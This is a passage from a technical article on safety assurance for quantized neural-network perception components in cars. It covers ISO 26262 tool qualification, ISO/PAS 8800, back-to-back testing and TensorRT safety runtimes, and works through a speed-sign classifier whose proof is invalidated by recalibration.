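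The property must also support a requirement on the vehicle. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) gives the example of a detector that must find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A robustness proof for 300 photographs doesn't establish that percentage, because it leaves out most of the images the car will receive. According to Hawkins, developers must tell the team responsible for the whole system when a safety requirement holds for only part of the input space. That notice should list the verified regions.

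### How ISO 26262 grades confidence in tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a clause on confidence in software tools. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, explains that the developer first records the tool's version, configuration, purpose and operating environment, along with the highest ASIL of the software it will help to build. The developer then makes two judgements:

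- *Tool impact* (TI) is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2.
- *Tool error detection* (TD) is TD1 if the developer has high confidence that other measures will prevent or detect the tool's errors, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is low or unknown.

Together these give the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

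| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* confirms. Bagnara labels TCL1 "low confidence", while Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* calls it the highest confidence level. Bagnara means the confidence required in the tool itself, which is low when other measures would catch its errors.

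For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or using one developed under a safety standard. It only recommends the other two methods, which are relying on experience from earlier use and assessing the tool's development process. Bagnara adds that validation must take place in the user's environment, with the exact configuration used in production.

The same tool can therefore have different levels in different projects. Bagnara, who is chief technology officer of a tool vendor, concludes that a tool can't be certified, only qualified for a particular use. A vendor's qualification kit can save the user most of the work, but the user is still responsible for the qualification.

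### Classifying a quantizer, a compiler and a verifier

The same process applies to AI tools. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* says that developers must classify their AI development and verification tools under this clause and qualify any at TCL2 or TCL3. The levels below are judgements that an assessor could dispute:

| Tool | Possible error | With weak checks | With strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizer | A wrong weight or scale | TCL3, if the only check is accuracy on test images | TCL1 for the proved property, if the proof uses the values in the finished engine |
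| Inference compiler | A program that computes another function | TCL3, if the only check is accuracy | TCL2 with exact layer comparison on the chip, TCL1 with validation of the entire compilation |
| Verifier | A false "proved" | TCL3, if nothing checks the result | TCL1, if an independent checker confirms every proof |

All three tools have an impact of TI2, so the difference lies in detection.

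Even serious mistakes by the quantizer don't weaken the proof if the verifier reads the stored weights. If the quantizer stores a weight of 34 as 43, the verifier analyzes the network with 43, and the proof succeeds only if the property holds for that network. An error bound calculated from the stored values also accounts for the mistake. The proof covers only that property, so the carmaker still needs other evidence that the quantizer hasn't reduced accuracy outside the verified regions.

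Veljanovska and Doran (2025) apply a similar idea to training in *Workflow for Safe-AI*. They train a network with an unqualified tool, then run a small validator to confirm that the layers, connections and fixed settings haven't changed. Only the validator needs qualification. Their validator deliberately allows weights to change, so one for a quantizer would also have to check the numerical values.

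TD1 is hard to justify for the compiler with tests alone. Google's XLA compiler silently produced wrong results despite having nearly 200,000 test cases. Exact comparison on the chip is much stronger than an accuracy test, but it can miss errors that appear only for rare values, so TD2 seems more reasonable.

A verifier qualifies as TI2 because it can fail to detect an error, even though it can't put one into the vehicle. Its own errors are unusually hard to catch. A proof is meant to cover inputs that nobody tests, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose a false proof, and a second verifier may share the first one's assumptions.

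The evidence a verifier needs also depends on how the carmaker uses the proof. Bagnara notes that a code checker needs stronger qualification if developers use its results to justify leaving out tests. Likewise, a verifier needs the strongest evidence when its proofs replace tests. If the carmaker runs every test anyway and the safety argument doesn't rely on the proof, the carmaker could reasonably claim TI1.

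### Back-to-back comparison

A quantized network needs two back-to-back comparisons of model and code, with different criteria:

| Comparison | Pass criterion | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized model and integer reference | Difference within the proved error bound | A wrong error bound or a faulty reference |
| Integer reference and engine on the chip | Every output byte equal | Wrong scales, a compiler error or a different rounding rule |

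Comparing the trained model directly with the engine can hide compiler errors. If quantization can move a score by 0.3, the tolerance has to be at least 0.3, and a compiler error that moves a score by 0.1 will usually pass. Checking quantization and compilation separately exposes such an error. The comparison with the idealized model is also an easy way to test the proof. If even one input in the region exceeds the bound, something in the analysis is wrong.

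According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass and fail criteria for each test of an AI component. Developers must also choose test cases using methods from ISO 26262, such as boundary values (here, rounding ties and clamping limits) and classes of equivalent inputs.

A test that covers all of the source code may not cover all of the compiled program. Bagnara shows a short C loop in which one test input executes every line. After heavy optimization, the compiled loop has separate branches for groups of four numbers and for the remainder, and the same test misses some of them. Tests that fully cover the conditions in C source may cover only 50% to 80% of those in the machine code. A network with fixed layer sizes is easier to test because its loops usually run the same number of times for every image, but saturation and clamping still depend on the values.

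Measures of similarity to the reference outputs make poor pass criteria. Cosine similarity, for example, measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 being a perfect match. NVIDIA (2026) reports in its automotive software release notes that some outputs of certain object detectors fall below a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the reference, but says that the highest-confidence detections remain accurate. Conversely, a high similarity doesn't guarantee a correct label. If the reference scores are 3.0 and 2.9 and the engine returns 2.9 and 3.0, the similarity is 0.9994 but the label is wrong.

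### What ISO/PAS 8800 says about deployment

According to Hawkins's summary, developers must identify the differences between the development environment and the *target execution environment*, here the vehicle chip and its software. They must evaluate how these differences could affect the safety requirements and, where necessary, define measures to deal with them. These differences include quantization, a different kernel and a new order of additions. Developers can evaluate them directly with an error bound or an exact comparison.

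Part of an annex in ISO's August 2024 draft covers the subject, with headings on demonstrating safety in the target environment, optimizing parameters, training a smaller network to imitate a larger one, and analyzing differences. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

ISO 26262 still covers hardware faults and conventional software errors. Hawkins uses a traffic-sign detector as an example and assumes that another part of the safety work deals with faults in the execution platform. The example includes formal verification evidence for the claim that the detector reaches the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5, but it doesn't discuss quantization or compare the model with the code on the chip. A team that copied its structure would have to add the premises about the specification, compiler, chip and faults.

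Perhaps few companies have reached this stage. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers, then conducted six more interviews to evaluate their guidance. Some interviewees knew of ISO/PAS 8800, but formal company-wide processes for following it were largely absent. The sample is small, and ISO/PAS 8800 was less than two years old at the time.

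### What suppliers certify

According to NVIDIA, the certification body TÜV SÜD has certified that the safety configurations of NVIDIA's automotive platform software, DriveOS 6.0 with the QNX operating system, conform to ASIL D. Slides from NVIDIA (2025) list a separate assessment of the chip, which meets ASIL D for systematic errors, but NVIDIA claims only that it does better than ASIL B for random faults. A function that needs ASIL D for random faults would therefore need further measures, such as a second computer.

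TensorRT 11.0.1 for DriveOS 7.2.5, released in July 2026, comes with three runtimes, the software that loads and executes an engine:

| Runtime | Where it runs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Workstations, Linux and standard QNX | General development, with engines of any kind |
| Proxy | Workstations and standard QNX | Development of safety engines, with no certification of its own |
| Safety | QNX Safety only | Safety engines in the vehicle |

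The package for QNX Safety contains the safety runtime, header files and documentation, but not the builder, which chooses the kernels and creates the engine on another computer. The builder is therefore a development tool that needs its own classification, even if the runtime is certified.

The release notes also show why a reviewer has to ask about exact versions. NVIDIA describes support for QNX Safety in this release as limited and warns of possible build errors, runtime errors and reduced accuracy. Some models that use sine or cosine may fail to load on QNX Safety. NVIDIA suggests using the proxy runtime instead, which lets development continue but provides no evidence about the safety runtime. A tuning program also reports the wrong TensorRT version, so a hash identifies the software more reliably than a log entry. A certificate for DriveOS 6.0 doesn't automatically cover 7.2.5, so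 the reviewer should ask for one that names the installed version.

Before version 11, TensorRT checked each network against a fixed list of permitted operations before building a safety engine. NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* explains that the builder now enforces the permitted scope during the build. NVIDIA says the old check wrongly rejected some valid networks. The builder's correctness now matters more, because nothing checks the scope in advance. A separate kernel checker examines the generated kernels.

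NVIDIA's planned *reference checker* comes closest to the comparison required for the safety argument. It will run each compiled kernel on the target board with boundary test cases, calculate the expected result independently on a CPU, and report any layer whose error exceeds a set tolerance. The checker will test kernels one at a time, so the carmaker will still need to run the complete engine to detect a wrong connection between them. For integer kernels, the carmaker should also ask whether the tolerance can be zero.

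None of these certificates proves a property of a particular network. A certified runtime can work perfectly and still execute a wrong engine. In the Qualcomm failure described earlier, for example, the engine ran without an error but gave wrong answers. Shin lists the SA8775P, an automotive chip, among the Qualcomm processors in that study. Similarly, the qualification kit that HighTec offers for its compiler on Infineon's AURIX TC4x supports confidence in the translation of C code, but doesn't cover the network or the tool that generated the C. For any vendor, including Texas Instruments, the reviewer should ask whether a certificate covers the chip, the runtime or the tool that builds the engine.

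### A worked case

A fictional 8-bit classifier with two hidden layers reads speed-limit signs from grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. The team has chosen 300 photographs and wants to prove that the label stays correct if each stored pixel changes by up to two steps. The smallest margin is for a photograph of a 30 sign, where the closest competing label is 80.

An ordinary verifier proves that the idealized margin in this region is at least 0.90. A second tool bounds how far quantization can reduce it:

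| Source of error | Largest reduction in margin |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights and biases | 0.20 |
| Rounding after the first hidden layer | 0.12 |
| Rounding after the second hidden layer | 0.25 |
| Rounding the final scores | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.62 |

The deployed margin is at least $0.90 - 0.62 = 0.28$ by the margin transfer argument. The team then compares the engine on the vehicle chip with an integer reference. All outputs match byte for byte on 5,000 ordinary images and 400 constructed boundary cases. Error-correcting memory protects the weights, and a separate analysis covers the other hardware faults.

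The reviewer asks for the engine's hash and finds that the hash in the comparison report differs from the hash of the released engine. After the comparison, the team had added 40 night images to the calibration set and rebuilt the engine. Headlight glare in one of the images produced an activation of 25.5 in the second hidden layer, where the previous maximum was 10.2. The quantizer sets the scale to the largest activation divided by 255, so the scale rose from 0.04 to 0.10. Accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 98.5%, and the rebuilt engine passed the release test.

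The specification no longer matches the engine, so the reviewer recalculates the error bound. Each activation can be wrong by half a step, or 0.05. The absolute differences between the output weights for 30 and 80 add up to 12.5, so this layer can now reduce the margin by $0.05 \times 12.5 = 0.625$. The total possible reduction becomes $0.20 + 0.12 + 0.625 + 0.05 = 0.995$, which exceeds the proved margin of 0.90. The team therefore no longer has a proof that the engine classifies every image in the region correctly, although it may still do so.

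The team can calculate the largest acceptable scale $s$ for this layer from the same numbers:

$$0.37 + \tfrac{s}{2} \times 12.5 < 0.90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s < 0.0848$$

The team fixes the scale at 0.08, which leaves a margin of 0.03. Activations above 20.4 are too large for the format, so the clamp will affect the glare image. Verified bounds show that no activation in any of the 300 regions reaches that value, but the team has to measure accuracy on night images again. It then rebuilds the engine, reads the scale back from the finished file, updates the integer reference and repeats the comparison on the chip. It also adds the limit of 0.0848 to the build script, so a future calibration can't exceed it without being noticed.

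The proof about the idealized model remains valid because the trained weights never changed. The evidence that the compiler is correct still comes from tests. For a network this small, the team could strengthen that evidence by generating C code and proving that each layer matches the specification.

### What to redo after a change

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a subclause on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying AI systems. For a proof about the deployed model, the minimum work depends on the premise that the change affects:

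| Change | What may no longer hold | Minimum to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New calibration data | Scales, error bound and integer proof | Read the new scales, recalculate the bound or integer proof, and repeat the comparison on the chip |
| Retrained weights | Every result about the network | All proofs, the comparison on the chip, and any fault analysis that uses the weights |
| New compiler version | Tool qualification, specification and compiled program | Reassess the tool, check the arithmetic and repeat the comparison on the chip |
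| Different kernels from the same file | Rounding, order of additions and use of saturating sums | Compare every layer, and rerun the verifier if the arithmetic changed |
| New chip revision | Execution, timing and failure rates | Repeat the comparison and timing tests, and review the hardware analysis |
| New camera or preprocessing | The input region | Check that real inputs still lie in the region, and extend the proof if they don't |
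| Verifier update | Nothing, unless the update fixes a soundness error | Run problems with known answers, and repeat any proofs that the error could affect |

Several of these changes can arrive together in one software update. The TensorRT 11.0.1 safety runtime accepts only engines built with the same version, so a carmaker that upgrades must rebuild every safety engine. Version 11 may also split an engine's work across several parallel streams by default, whereas version 10 always used one in safety engines. Developers can keep the old behaviour with a build setting. Otherwise they have to adapt the application and repeat the timing tests. This release also does not support NVIDIA's separate deep learning accelerator, so a network that used it has to stay on version 10 or move to the GPU, which changes both the kernels and the hardware.

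To make such changes hard to miss, the team can store each piece of evidence with the hashes of the files it depends on, such as the trained model, calibration images, compiler, engine and preprocessing code. A script can mark evidence as out of date when a hash changes and block the release until someone has reviewed that evidence. In the worked case, this check would have stopped the release as soon as the team added the 40 night images.
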